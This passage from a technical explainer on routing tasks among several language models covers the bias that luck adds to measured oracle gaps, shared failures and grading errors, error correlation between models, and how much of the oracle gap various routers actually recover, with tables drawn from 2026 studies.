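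With one run per model and task, every measured success rate is either 0% or 100%, so the two limits are measured as equal. On MATH-500, the measured difference between them is 1.1 points with two runs, 3.0 with ten and 3.5 with thirty. Many published oracle gaps are therefore hard to interpret. On LLMRouterBench, a collection of results from 33 models, the best routers score about 20 points below the oracle. Chen points out that we can't tell from this collection how much of that gap a router could close, because it has only one run per model and question.

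Fowler and colleagues, mostly from Martian, tried to estimate a perfect router's score for 21 models on 16 benchmarks. They ran each model ten times on each task. Picking the model with the highest measured success rate still gives too high a score, because the ten runs contain some luck. If L models are equally good at each task, each has G runs and the errors follow a normal distribution, the result is approximately

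measured oracle ≈ true oracle + σ × √(2 ln L / G),

where σ is the standard deviation of a single result. The last term is the bias. It grows slowly with the number of models, and halving it takes four times as many runs. For 21 models and ten runs it is about 0.78σ. An exact calculation for pass-or-fail results shows how bad this can get. If all 21 models have a 50% chance on a task, the best of them will have passed about 79% of its ten runs on average.

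To correct the bias, Fowler and colleagues fitted a curve to the way the measured oracle falls as the number of runs, G, rises, and extended it to an unlimited number of runs. The simple form of the curve is α + βG^(−λ), where α is the corrected score, β (here unrelated to the all-wrong rate) is the size of the bias and λ is how fast the bias shrinks. This form fits well only from about 50 runs, and they had ten, so they used a more flexible curve. They checked it on simulated data and against a second method, which estimates each task's difficulty and topic and each model's aptitude for each topic. Extrapolating from ten runs still adds uncertainty to every corrected figure.

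After the correction, a perfect router would make 54% fewer errors than the best single model, averaged over the 16 benchmarks. Benchmarks that are almost solved strongly influence this average. On TruthfulQA, for example, a rise from 98.8% to 99.5% counts as a 57% reduction. Mean accuracy rises from 82.4% to 88.8%, which removes only 36% of the errors. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where agents carry out tasks on a computer's command line, the score rises from 40.8% to 49.0%, or 14% fewer errors, the smallest reduction of any benchmark. Fowler and colleagues kept the same model throughout each agent task, so a system that switched models partway might gain more. Their pool of models, which includes GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, is about a year old.

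The bias in the measured scores was small, averaging 1.2%, partly because most models gave nearly the same result every time on most tasks. The models averaged 83% on a scale where 0% means a coin flip on every task and 100% means the same result in every run. The bias matters more on some benchmarks, such as BigCodeBench, a programming test where the uncorrected oracle scores 53.6% and the corrected one 49.1%. The best single model scores 35.8%, so luck accounts for a quarter of the uncorrected oracle's lead over it.

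The average bias in cost was much larger, at 37.5%. Fowler and colleagues describe it as an overestimate, but their benchmark figures indicate an underestimate, because the average cost per task rose from 5.4 cents to 8.3 cents after the correction. A company that relied on the uncorrected figures would therefore expect perfect routing to be cheaper than it is.

### What share of the gap survives

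The table compares these results. For Chen and for Fowler and colleagues, the apparent gap is the one that a single run of each model would show, and the surviving part is the amount a perfect router could gain. For the other two pools, the surviving part comes from choosing models on some runs and scoring them on others, which is a stricter test.

| Pool and tasks | Apparent gap | Part that survives | Share |
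|---|---|---|---|
| Cakiroglu and colleagues, five seeds of one model, geometry | 11.3 points | 2.0 points | 18% |
| Wang, four video set-ups | 0.426 | 0.199 | 47% |
| Fowler and colleagues, 21 models, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 16.6 points | 8.2 points | 49% |
| Teng-Ruei Chen, 11 models, MATH-500 | 8.6 points | 5.1 points | 59% |
| Fowler and colleagues, 21 models, mean of 16 benchmarks | 9.3 points | 6.4 points | 69% |
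| Teng-Ruei Chen, 11 models, GPQA-Diamond | 37.4 points | 32.3 points | 86% |
| Teng-Ruei Chen, 11 models, GSM8K | 3.0 points | 2.7 points | 88% |

Roughly half to nine tenths of the apparent gap remains in pools of different models, compared with less than a fifth in the pool of near-identical copies. The high share on GPQA-Diamond calls for some caution because its questions are multiple-choice. At a low temperature, a model that does not know the answer may guess the same letter in nearly every run. If that letter is correct, the model will keep succeeding without skill, and more runs will not reveal that it is guessing.

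The oracle gap depends on the mix of tasks as well as the pool of models. In simulations by Fowler and colleagues, the gap was smallest when nearly all tasks came from one topic and largest when they were spread evenly over 30. They gave each simulated model different strengths by topic, so the result illustrates how specialisation would help more than it shows that real models specialise this way. It suggests that a company with one narrow workflow should expect less benefit from a pool than a benchmark of mixed tasks implies.

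Even a reproducible difference can be impossible to predict from the task. Wang found that prompts helped predict which of the 16 video set-ups would do best, partly because cheap settings work well enough for only some prompts. The same analysis found almost no predictable specialisation among twelve closed video models, each with a single setting. Companies that buy models as finished services often have a pool like these twelve, unless they also vary settings such as how long a model reasons.

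Nobody has measured the surviving share for KWBench. If it were between 50% and 90%, a perfect router over the eight leading models would pass between 39% and 48% of the tasks, compared with 27% for Opus alone and 51% for the one-run oracle. The game-building results of Turkel and colleagues are less likely to be luck, because a model had to pass most of its 16 attempts at a task to be counted as solving it. But a model with a success rate near 50% could still meet or miss that threshold by chance.

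## Picking models that fail on different tasks

A system that returns one of its models' answers can pass at most 1 − β of the tasks, so a system using A, B and C can gain at most 20 points over A alone. This limit assumes that each model answers each task once. If a model can try again, it may pass a task that it failed in the grid.

### Why pairwise correlation cannot reveal β

Researchers often describe a pool by the average correlation between its models' errors. If two models fail shares p₁ and p₂ of the tasks and both fail on a share b, their error correlation is

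ρ = (b − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The correlation between two models' failures is 0 if the failures are independent and 1 if the models fail on exactly the same tasks. Model A fails 40% of the tasks, model B fails 45% and both fail 27.5%, so the correlation between their failures is 0.39.

With two models, ρ and the two failure rates determine β. With three or more they do not, as Josef Chen, who derived the 1 − β limit, shows with an example of two pools. It takes only four tasks to write out, with the three models in each pool called X, Y and Z:

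| Task | Solved in pool P by | Solved in pool Q by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | X, Y and Z | Y and Z |
| 2 | X only | X and Z |
| 3 | Y only | X and Y |
| 4 | Z only | none |

In both pools, every model solves two of the four tasks and every pair of models fails together on exactly one, so all the pairwise correlations are 0. But β, the share of tasks that every model fails, is 0 in pool P and 1/4 in pool Q. An oracle would therefore solve all four tasks in P but only three in Q. A majority vote would do better in Q, where it would solve three tasks, than in P, where it would solve one. Because pools with the same correlations can have different values of β, a company has to find β by counting the tasks that all its models fail.

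### A limit on the gain before building anything

That count comes from a sample of tasks, so it has a margin of error. Chen turns it into what he calls a certificate, an upper bound on the gain that needs no router:

1. Run every model on n graded tasks and count the K tasks that all of them fail.
2. Calculate the lowest β that is plausible given K and n, using the Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for proportions.
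3. Subtract this value from 1 to get the highest plausible ceiling.
4. Subtract a cautious estimate of the best model's pass rate. The estimate has to allow for the fact that the same tasks showed which model was best.

In the 200-task example, K is 40 and the lowest plausible β is about 14.7%, so the ceiling is at most 85.3%. A's pass rate could plausibly be as low as 51%, so the certificate limits the gain to about 34 points, compared with a direct estimate of 20. The bound is loose with only 200 tasks. A low bound is a good reason not to build a router, but a router may still fail to help when the bound is high.

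### The blind spots that turned out to be grading errors

Chen first published the study in June 2026, with 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 MATH-500 competition problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to all the pairwise correlations predicted that this would happen on only 2.3%. The excess looked like weaknesses shared across the industry, and Chen reported similar ones in programming and science.

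In September Chen audited the data and traced all 17 cases to errors in the evaluation. One was a truncated answer. The other 16 were grading defects, with reference answers such as "x=5" or "864 inches²" that no response could match. *When Every Model Is Wrong at Once, No Ensemble Can Win* (2026), Chen's web page on the study, gives the corrected counts:

| Tasks | All models fail, June | All models fail, September |
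|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 17 of 330 | 0 of 330 |
| MATH-Hard, harder competition problems | 13 of 298 | none |
| Competition programming | 5 of 63 | none |
| GPQA-Diamond without answer options | 10 of 79 | 0 of 54 |
| MMLU-Pro, mixed academic questions | 1 of 124 | 1 of 124 |

Most of the ten GPQA-Diamond questions in the June count made no sense without their answer options. The September test uses only questions that can be understood without them. A panel of five models graded the answers by majority vote. If all five had to accept an answer, 4 of the 54 questions would remain unsolved by any model. Raters also judged the one remaining MMLU-Pro question ambiguous.

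The audit also shrank the oracle gap on MATH-500, from 11.2 points (37 problems) in June to 1.2 points (four problems), while the best model's pass rate rose from 83.6% to 98.8%. The 17 all-fail problems cannot explain the smaller gap, because marking them correct for every model raises the scores of the best model and the oracle equally. The grader must also have rejected right answers from some models on problems where it accepted them from others, and in the grid these errors look the same as real differences in the models' strengths.

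With the corrected figures, the certificate for MATH-500 starts from K = 0, so the ceiling is 100%. The cautious estimate for the best of the 67 models is 95.2%, so the certificate cannot rule out a gain of up to 4.8 points.

A company can't safely ignore β because of these zeros. Finding no all-fail problems among 330 is compatible with a true rate of about 1%, and finding none among 54 is compatible with a rate of nearly 7%. Few companies will run all 67 models, and a pool of three may well fail together on problems that one of the other 64 would solve.

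### Reading every task that all models fail

Evaluators should read every task that all models fail before calling it a blind spot, because the question or its answer key may be faulty. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested twelve models on medical questions and had Claude Opus 5.5 audit the answer keys. Opus found fault with 65 of the 107 questions that all twelve models missed. Of those 65, it judged that 18 had a wrong key, one had an outdated key, 24 were ambiguous, and 22 had another equally defensible answer. It also found fault with 60 of the 445 questions on which the four leading models disagreed, but with none of 60 randomly chosen questions that all twelve answered correctly.

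Using a model as the auditor is risky because it may make the same mistake as the models it is checking. On 94 of the 107 questions, at least eight models agreed on an answer that differed from the key, and on 45 of those 94, Opus gave that answer too. On those 45 questions, the key may be wrong or the models may all be wrong, and only a clinician can settle which.

Someone reviewing failures can sort them into the three categories used in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026). In a model error, the task is sound but the answer is wrong. In a grader error, the grader rejects a right answer. In a benchmark error, the task or its reference solution is defective. Agent tasks can be defective in additional ways. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, list hidden dependencies on the test environment, incomplete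 specifications and graders that recognise too few correct outcomes. For example, if the test account in the refund task had no permission to issue refunds, every model would fail. The record of the agent's steps would reveal this, but the final pass or fail would not. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro that uses such records, along with the models' attempts and the task data.

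Some shared wrong answers still count as model failures after someone reads them. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examined six questions, from a set of 198 science questions, on which a panel of four models agreed on a wrong answer, and classed four as genuine failures. In one of the four, every model gave an enthalpy of formation as 1900 kJ/mol, while the answer key has 11.44 kJ/g. Even this case is debatable, since the two answers give the same quantity, one per mole and the other per gram.

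*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) provides stronger evidence from tests in which small models made rough numerical estimates. Their average errors on each item had a correlation of 0.83 between models, or about 0.65 on measures less sensitive to extreme values, so the models tended to be wrong on the same items and in the same direction. An audit cast doubt on only 5.5% of the reference answers, and removing those items made little difference to the results.

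Suppose the company reads its 40 all-fail tasks and removes the 24 that are broken. β falls from 20% to 9% (16/176), but the 40 tasks that A fails and another model solves remain. To check those, the company also has to read the tasks that only B or C passes, because a faulty grader can create such tasks too, as it did on MATH-500.

### What makes models fail together

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, using more than 350 models. Among 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions, pairs did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on 12,032 questions, most with ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

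Models from the same company agreed on about 7 percentage points more of their errors in the larger pool and 2 points more in the smaller one. A shared base architecture added almost 8 points in the larger pool, the only one with architecture data. More accurate models also agreed on more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. For two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average, the regression predicts about 5 points more agreement in the larger pool and 13 or 14 in the smaller one.

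Models from different companies can still give the same wrong answers. A Google model and a Writer model gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published link between the two models.

These figures describe which wrong answer the models choose, while β depends only on whether they all fail. Models can often choose the same wrong answer and still rarely all fail on the same question. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models chose the same wrong option 87% of the time when they got a question wrong. Yet at least one of them was right on 98.4% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Identical errors do most harm to a majority vote, which scored only 84.3% in that study.

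The correlation may also come more from the questions than from the models. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the same two sets of results and allowed some questions to be harder than others for every model. Most of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. But the result depends on which models the analysis includes. When Jo and colleagues estimated difficulty from OpenAI's models alone, those models' results looked uncorrelated, because the method treats any question that they all fail as hard. As models from other companies were added, the correlation among OpenAI's models reappeared. Jo and colleagues conclude that the data are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

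The reason A, B and C all fail the same 16 sound tasks matters to a company that is thinking of adding a fourth model. If the tasks are hard for any model, a model from another supplier will not help. If the three models learned the same mistake from similar data, a model with different training might. The company can find out by running a few outside models on those tasks.

Not all evidence links higher accuracy to more shared failures. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) tested 12 models on commonsense and found that the weaker open-weight models had the most failures in common, while Claude Opus 4.7 resembled the others least. However, it measured this by the Jaccard overlap of the failures, which rises with the failure rate even if models fail independently. The expected overlap is about 11% for two independent models that each fail 20% of the tasks, and 67% if each fails 80%.

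Models may also fail on the same tasks because they learned from similar text, or because one was trained on another's outputs, a practice called distillation. Companies rarely publish enough for outsiders to check. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) therefore estimate how similar two models are using only the text they produce. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compared them with a compression program. Two answers share a lot of structure if they take up much less space when compressed together than separately. The measure excludes any similarity that answer length and character frequencies would explain.

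On ten benchmarks, pairs of models with less structure in common chose the same wrong answer less often. The average correlation between structural difference and shared wrong answers was −0.22 (95% interval −0.31 to −0.12), after allowing for the models' accuracy and for how similar their answers were in meaning. With two better measures of meaning, the correlation weakened to −0.13 and −0.11. Tieman and Markou also compared the 200 most diverse sets of five models with other sets of similar accuracy. The diverse sets had 0.39 fewer questions per 100 that all five models got wrong, and their majority votes were wrong on 11.4 questions per 100, compared with 12.7 for the other sets.

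A reduction in β of less than half a point is too small to be a basis for choosing which models to buy. But the method needs no graded tasks, so it could help a company decide which models to test first. The method does not show why the models resemble each other. Tieman and Markou suggest shared training data, shared architectures and perhaps distillation, but they did not test these explanations.

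### Weighing difference against accuracy

Rearranging the formula for ρ gives the share of tasks that two models both fail:

β = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

A partner for A can therefore lower β by failing less often or by failing on different tasks. C's errors are less correlated with A's (0.33) than B's are (0.39), but C also fails more often, so A and C both fail on 60 tasks, compared with 55 for A and B. C's correlation with A would have to be about 0.23 for C to be as good a partner as B.

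Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found the same trade-off in real models. They had 15 open-weight models from five families judge whether claims were true, and used simple classifiers to read the verdicts from the models' internal activity. The average error correlation was 0.26 for pairs from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. But both models accepted the same false claim almost as often in different-family pairs (8.9% of the time) as in same-family pairs (9.8%). With another type of classifier, different-family pairs did slightly worse, at 8.9% against 8.4%. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a company learns far more from testing particular pairs than from knowing whether the models come from different families.

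### Choosing a set in which at least one model succeeds

Choosing the models with the highest pass rates can produce a pool of models that fail on mostly the same tasks. *FlexRouter* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a system to choose a set of models for each question so that at least one is likely to be right.

The system gives each model a quality score q between 0 and 1 for the question, and each pair of models a similarity K, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. It takes the model with the highest score first. The value of adding a second model is

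q₂² × (1 − K²),

where q₂ is the second model's quality and K its similarity to the first. Suppose the first model has a quality of 0.8. A second model that is just as good but very similar to it (K = 0.9) is worth 0.64 × 0.19, or 0.12. A weaker model with a quality of 0.6 that is much less similar (K = 0.3) is worth 0.36 × 0.91, or 0.33, so the system prefers it. For larger sets, a determinant extends the same calculation to all the similarities at once.

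The system learns the scores and similarities from records of which models answered which questions correctly. Training lowers the probability of picking a set in which every model fails. It doesn't teach the system to imitate a single correct set, because many different sets can include a model that answers correctly.

The system stops adding models when the next one is worth less than a chosen fraction of what the first is worth. With a fraction of 0.2, the cut-off in the example is 0.2 × 0.64, or 0.128. If only the first model has been selected, the system would add the weaker model but not the near-duplicate.

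Wei and colleagues tested the system on recorded results from thousands of models, letting it choose up to ten per question. With 3,811 models to choose from, the chosen set included a right answer for 86.3% of questions on average, compared with 83.3% for EmbedLLM, a method that scores each model separately. With 5,000 models and different benchmarks, the figures were 99.1% and 98.0%. EmbedLLM did better on MATH, where Wei and colleagues think a few specialist models account for most of the success.

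The stopping rule saves many runs and lowers coverage modestly. On the training benchmarks of the larger pool, sets of ten models included a right answer for 98.9% of questions. Coverage fell to 97.7% with a fraction of 0.2, which reduced the average set to 6.4 models, and to 88.3% with a fraction of 0.5, which reduced it to 1.4.

These percentages are union coverage for the chosen models, not the accuracy of a finished system, because the experiment has no step that picks a final answer. Guessing also inflates them on multiple-choice tests. On WinoGrande, where each question has two possible answers, FlexRouter's sets included the right one 99.8% of the time, but ten random guesses would include it 99.9% of the time.

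A company choosing a fixed pool from a handful of models can use the same objective with a simpler method. It can compare the union coverage of every possible set on half of its tasks, then check the best few sets on the other half in case the top one scored best by chance.

### When a weaker model earns its place

C has the lowest pass rate of the three models, but it solves 15 tasks that A and B both fail. Whether to keep C depends on how the system will use it.

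In a cascade with a reliable check, C runs only on the 55 tasks that A and B have failed. Its value there depends on how many of those it solves, which is 15, or 27%, and hardly at all on its 45% pass rate across all tasks. If another run of A would also solve about 15 of them, C adds nothing over rerunning A. If A would solve only five, C is worth adding, provided that the extra successes justify the cost of running it.

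Without a check, C has to replace A on some tasks. C solves 20 tasks that A fails but fails 50 that A solves, so it is more often the wrong choice than the right one. It is useful only if the company can recognise in advance a type of task on which it beats A. For example, if most of those 20 tasks were supplier invoices in Spanish, and C rarely failed on such invoices where A succeeded, the company could send all Spanish invoices from suppliers to C and use A for everything else.

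## Sending each task to one model in advance

A company that sends Spanish supplier invoices to C and everything else to A already has a simple router. More complex routers learn from past results which model to choose.

### How a router is built

Most routers take four steps:

1. Run every model in the pool on a set of graded tasks and record the outcomes, as in the grid for A, B and C.
2. Turn each task into numbers. An embedding model usually does this by converting a text into a list of several hundred numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
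3. Fit a predictor that estimates each model's chance of success, and its cost, from those numbers.
4. For each new task, pick the model with the highest value of q − λc, where q is the predicted quality, c is the predicted cost and λ is the weight on cost.

*Pretrain Once, Route Anywhere* (Lai and Ye, 2026) applies this rule to costs scaled between 0 and 1, so the choice of λ is a matter of preference. When costs are in dollars, the value of a finished task determines λ. If success is worth v dollars more than failure, running a model has an expected value of vq − c, plus a constant that is the same for every model. This ranks the models in the same order as q − c/v, so λ = 1/v.

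Suppose A has an 80% chance of completing a task and costs $0.30, while C has a 72% chance and costs $0.05. If success is worth $2, λ is 0.5. A then scores 0.80 − 0.15 = 0.65 and C scores 0.72 − 0.025 = 0.695, so the router picks C. If success is worth $10, λ is 0.1 and the router picks A, which scores 0.77 to C's 0.715. The two models score the same when success is worth about $3.

### The main designs

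The simplest design is a table that assigns one model to each type of task. It needs a label for each task and enough graded examples of each type. Companies often have the labels already. *Task-Aware LLM Routing with Multi-Level Task-Profile-Guided Data Synthesis for Cold-Start Scenarios* (2026) favours this approach when a router starts without any results from the tasks it will face. In its tests, predictions guided by task type were more robust than separate predictions for each query.

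A nearest-neighbour router needs no labels or training. It finds the recorded tasks whose embeddings are closest to the new task's and averages each model's results on them. If model A solved 12 of the 20 nearest tasks and model B solved 15, the router predicts a 60% chance that A will solve the new task and a 75% chance that B will. A variant sorts the recorded tasks into clusters in advance and looks up each model's results in the nearest cluster.

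Trained classifiers learn a formula that predicts each model's success from the embedding. They range from logistic regression to routers that are themselves language models with billions of parameters. Some are trained without answer keys. Zooter, for example, learns from a reward model, a model trained to rate answers. The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) notes that Zooter adapts poorly to new models because its training assumes a fixed pool of models.

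RouteLLM (2024) sends each query to either a strong model or a weak one. It learns from preference data, which records which of two answers was better, to estimate the chance that the strong model would give the better answer. If that chance exceeds a threshold, it calls the strong model. This design suited a time when the main question was whether a cheap model would be good enough, but it cannot choose among several strong models with different strengths.

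Item-response models come from exam design. The simplest gives each AI model an ability a and each task a difficulty d, and predicts a success rate of 1/(1 + e^(d − a)). The AI model with the highest ability has the highest predicted success rate on every task, so the router always picks it when λ = 0. With λ above 0, the router can still save money on very easy and very hard tasks, where a cheaper model is predicted to succeed almost as often. The formula needs several abilities per model to represent one that is better than another at contracts but worse at code.

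A language model can also act as the router. *Learning Agent Routing From Early Experience* (2026) gives a language model similar past questions, with the outputs and response times of a light model and a full agent. The language model then chooses which of the two should handle the new question. This needs no graded answers but adds a model call to every task. *Router-R1* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to call other models over several rounds, so it receives some answers before making its later choices.

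New models appear every few weeks, and several designs can add one without retraining the router. UniRoute (*Universal Model Routing for Efficient LLM Inference*, 2025) sorts tasks into clusters, runs the new model on a graded sample of tasks, and describes the model by its error rate in each cluster. It then sends each new task to the model with the lowest cost-adjusted error in that task's cluster. *RouteProfile* (2026) tests whether public information about a model can replace the graded sample.

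Lai and Ye trained a router called RouteFM on 1.73 million recorded outcomes without identifying which model produced them, so it had to learn to infer any model's strengths from a few of that model's past results. On MMR-Bench, a multimodal benchmark excluded from its training, RouteFM had only eight results per model but scored 2.23 points higher than the strongest method they compared it with. This shows that a router can adapt quickly to a new pool of models, but not that it beats the best model in that pool.

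### How accurate a router has to be

Let D be the share of disagreement tasks, L the oracle gap, and e the share of disagreement tasks on which the router picks a model that fails. The oracle solves every disagreement task, and the router solves all of them except a share e. On the other tasks the choice makes no difference. The router's pass rate is therefore D × e below the oracle's, while the best single model's is L below it. The router's gain over the best model is

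gain = L − D × e,

which is positive only if e < L/D. Cakiroglu and colleagues derive this break-even condition for pools in which a model counts as solving a task if its success rate reaches a chosen threshold, but it holds equally for a single run.

In the 200-task example, L is 20% and D is 50%, so a router must fail on fewer than 40% of the disagreement tasks to beat A. This threshold, L/D, is always the best model's failure rate on the disagreement tasks, and here A fails on 40 of the 100. A router that fails on 30% of these tasks gains 5 points over A, a quarter of the oracle gap, and one that fails on 20% gains 10 points. Choosing a model at random fails on about 53% and loses almost 7 points.

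Larger pools often make the target harder to reach, because a smaller share of their models succeeds on a typical disagreement task. Maloo's eight KWBench models disagree on 111 tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 fails 52 of them (47%), while a random choice would fail about 66%, so a router would have to choose much better than chance just to match Opus.

### How much of the gap routers collect

*LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten routing methods, some on 20 small open models and others on 13 flagship models of 2025. *Routeability Before Routing* (Lu, Kjorvezir and colleagues, 2026) used one standard router on 66 models and four benchmarks. That router predicts every model's score from embeddings of the prompt and picks the model with the highest predicted score. Josef Chen tested four routers on 15 models, using an easy mix of school mathematics, general knowledge, science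 and competition problems.

The table gives the share of the oracle gap closed by the router, or by the best router where there were several. A negative share means the router did worse than always using the best single model.

| Study and tasks | Models | Oracle gap (points) | Share collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, small models, 15 datasets | 20 | 23.6 | 17% |
| Li and colleagues, flagship models, 10 datasets | 13 | 19.7 | 13% |
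| Josef Chen, easy mix | 15 | 4.4 | 9% |
| Lu, Kjorvezir and colleagues, Omni-MATH | 66 | 20.0 | 8% |
| Lu, Kjorvezir and colleagues, GPQA | 66 | 19.3 | −14% |
| Lu, Kjorvezir and colleagues, MMLU-Pro | 66 | 9.1 | −15% |
| Lu, Kjorvezir and colleagues, IFEval | 66 | under 5 | −32% |

Two of the positive results may be due to chance. Josef Chen's 9% has a 95% interval from −67% to 50%, and the Omni-MATH result is not statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests (p = 0.09).

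Josef Chen's 9% came from a logistic regression on the words and subject of each question. A stronger predictor of each model's success, built from many small decision trees, got −9%, and a classifier trained to name the best model directly got −127%. The fourth router was GPT-5-mini, which read each question along with a short description of every model's strengths. It sent every question to the best single model, so it closed none of the gap. Chen calculated these figures before correcting the MATH-500 grades. Because MATH-500 supplied some of the questions, part of the small gap that the routers tried to close may not have been real.

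The shares for the small models look low partly because the oracle's score is so high. On GPQA, a set of four-option science questions, the best of the 20 models scores 59.3% and the oracle scores 97.0%. Twenty random guesses would include the right option more than 99% of the time, so the oracle can score high through lucky guesses, which no router can predict.

### Why better routers hardly help

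The choice of router design makes little difference. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 methods on five benchmarks, tuning each one separately. The top five differed by 0.22 points on average, and the best set-up on each benchmark was still 10.6 to 29.4 points below the oracle. The nearest-neighbour router came in the top three on every benchmark. Two good routers could choose different models on as many as 70% of the queries and still have almost the same accuracy, because each solved about as many queries that the other missed as the other solved that it missed.

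More data did not help much either. Lu, Zhang and colleagues raised the number of training queries for a pool of nine models from 23,027 to 302,371, and trained a larger embedding model together with the router. Average accuracy over eight designs rose by 1.24 points to 69.4%, still 13.3 points below the oracle. The nearest-neighbour router also reached 69.4% with the larger data set and embedding model, without any training.

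Most of the missed gains are on queries that only a few of the models answer correctly. With the nine-model pool, these queries make up 14% of the total but account for 65% of the gap between routers and the oracle. Li and colleagues found the same weakness in one of their best routers, which picked a correct model only 24.6% of the time when at most three of their 20 small models were right.

Luck explains little of the gap between the routers and the oracle in the nine-model pool. Lu, Zhang and colleagues ran each model ten times and counted a query as solved only if most of the answers were right, and the oracle's score fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%. The differences between models are therefore mostly stable, but the routers fail to predict them from the query text. Grading may account for some of these differences. Two thirds of the test queries are reading and question-answering tasks,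 many of them graded by exact match or word overlap, so a model that consistently words correct answers differently from the reference will fail in every run. The gap between the best router and the oracle is 15.6 points on these tasks and 6.5 on mathematics, though the mathematics group has only 128 queries.

Ties between models can also make the training labels mostly noise. On a typical GPQA question in the study by Lu, Kjorvezir and colleagues, 36 of the 66 models share the top score. If the training label is one of those 36 chosen at random, even a router that always picks a top-scoring model would match the label only once in 36 times. This probably contributed to the −127% result, since Josef Chen's direct classifier learned from easy questions that many models get right. Predicting every model's score, as the router in the 66-model study does, avoids the problem.

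Omni-MATH has about the same oracle gap as GPQA, yet it was the only one of the four benchmarks where this router came out ahead. Its grades have five levels instead of two, and a single model scores higher than all the others on 8.4% of its questions, compared with 1.1% for GPQA. A company that grades its tasks only as pass or fail may similarly miss differences between models that a router could learn from.

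### Collapse onto one model

A router collapses when it sends almost everything to one model regardless of the task. Weak predictions can cause this. If the text of a task reveals little, a predictor does best by keeping its estimates close to each model's overall pass rate, which is 60% for A, 55% for B and 45% for C. The router then picks A unless something in the task raises B's estimate by at least five points relative to A's. Lu, Zhang and colleagues found this tendency in the routers they examined, which chose the model with the best overall record far more often than its share of the correct answers on hard queries would justify. The routers also chose in much the same way on hard queries as on all queries.

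Unbalanced training data can also cause collapse. In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026), routers had to predict which tier of model each query needed, and 79.3% of the queries needed only the lowest tier. The trained routers were no more accurate, or barely more accurate, than always choosing that tier. They almost never recognised a query that needed a stronger model. One router sent 621 queries to a model that was too weak and only one to a model that was stronger than necessary. Its accuracy was 78.7%, but fell to 39.2% on medical questions, where the lowest tier was sufficient less often. Weighting the tiers equally in training restored some ability to recognise when a query needed a higher tier.

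A company can therefore detect a collapse from a log of which model received each task, but not from overall accuracy. It can also check how many of the tasks that only B or C solves went to those models. A third sign is a score that stays the same when the input changes. In the results of Lu, Zhang and colleagues, on each of the five benchmarks, the HybridLLM router has exactly the same accuracy with all six embedding models, which suggests that the text had no influence on its choices.

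A router that always picks the same model may be working correctly. If A is the best choice for every kind of task that the router can distinguish, a good router will always pick A. The company can then remove the router and call A directly.

### Where routing has worked

The best result with flagship models comes from Avengers-Pro, a router that sorts tasks into 64 clusters and needs no neural-network training of its own. Li and colleagues found that it averaged 68.6% accuracy, compared with 66.0% for GPT-5, the best single model. At a setting that matched GPT-5's accuracy, it cost 31.7% less.

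The accuracy gain came from three of the ten datasets:

| Dataset | GPT-5 | Avengers-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench, software issues | 16.7% | 35.2% |
| SimpleQA, factual questions | 48.5% | 57.6% |
| ArenaHard, open-ended requests | 69.9% | 75.9% |

On the other seven datasets, Avengers-Pro scored slightly below GPT-5. The largest gain was on software issues, where GPT-5 did unusually badly in this test and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 35.3%. A router can easily distinguish a software issue from a trivia question, so it could learn to avoid GPT-5 for software issues. A company whose tasks all resembled one of those seven datasets would have gained no accuracy, although it might still have saved money.

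The small models show the same pattern. Qwen3-8B is the best of them overall, but it solves only 55% of the problems in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises. Qwen2.5-Coder, a model trained for programming, and the cluster-based router both solve 76%. When Li and colleagues picked the best model for each dataset in hindsight, the average was 73.1% for the small models and 69.2% for the flagships. In both pools, the best router achieved about four fifths of this smaller gain from choosing one model per dataset. The routers seem to have learned mainly to recognize the type of task.

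RouteLLM, which chose between GPT-5 and the much cheaper Qwen3-235B, averaged 67.7%, but most of its lead over GPT-5 came from ArenaHard, where the grades look unreliable. Another router, GraphRouter, at its cheapest setting matched Qwen3-235B almost exactly in cost and in scores on the other nine datasets, so it must have picked Qwen nearly every time. Yet it scored 85.1% on ArenaHard, compared with Qwen's 74.2%. Without ArenaHard, RouteLLM's lead over GPT-5 is only about 0.7 points, while Avengers-Pro's is still 2.3.

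Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, tested how well a plain table works with newer models. Fourteen models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 294 questions twice, covering seven types of task in Korean, English and Hindi. Lee counted a question as correct only if the model got it right both times. Opus 5, the best single model, got 245 questions right, and the oracle got 274. Assigning each type of task to its best model gave 266, recovering 21 of the 29 questions in the gap, or 72%. Choosing by language as well added two more. Seven of the eight questions that task type alone could not recover were coding problems.

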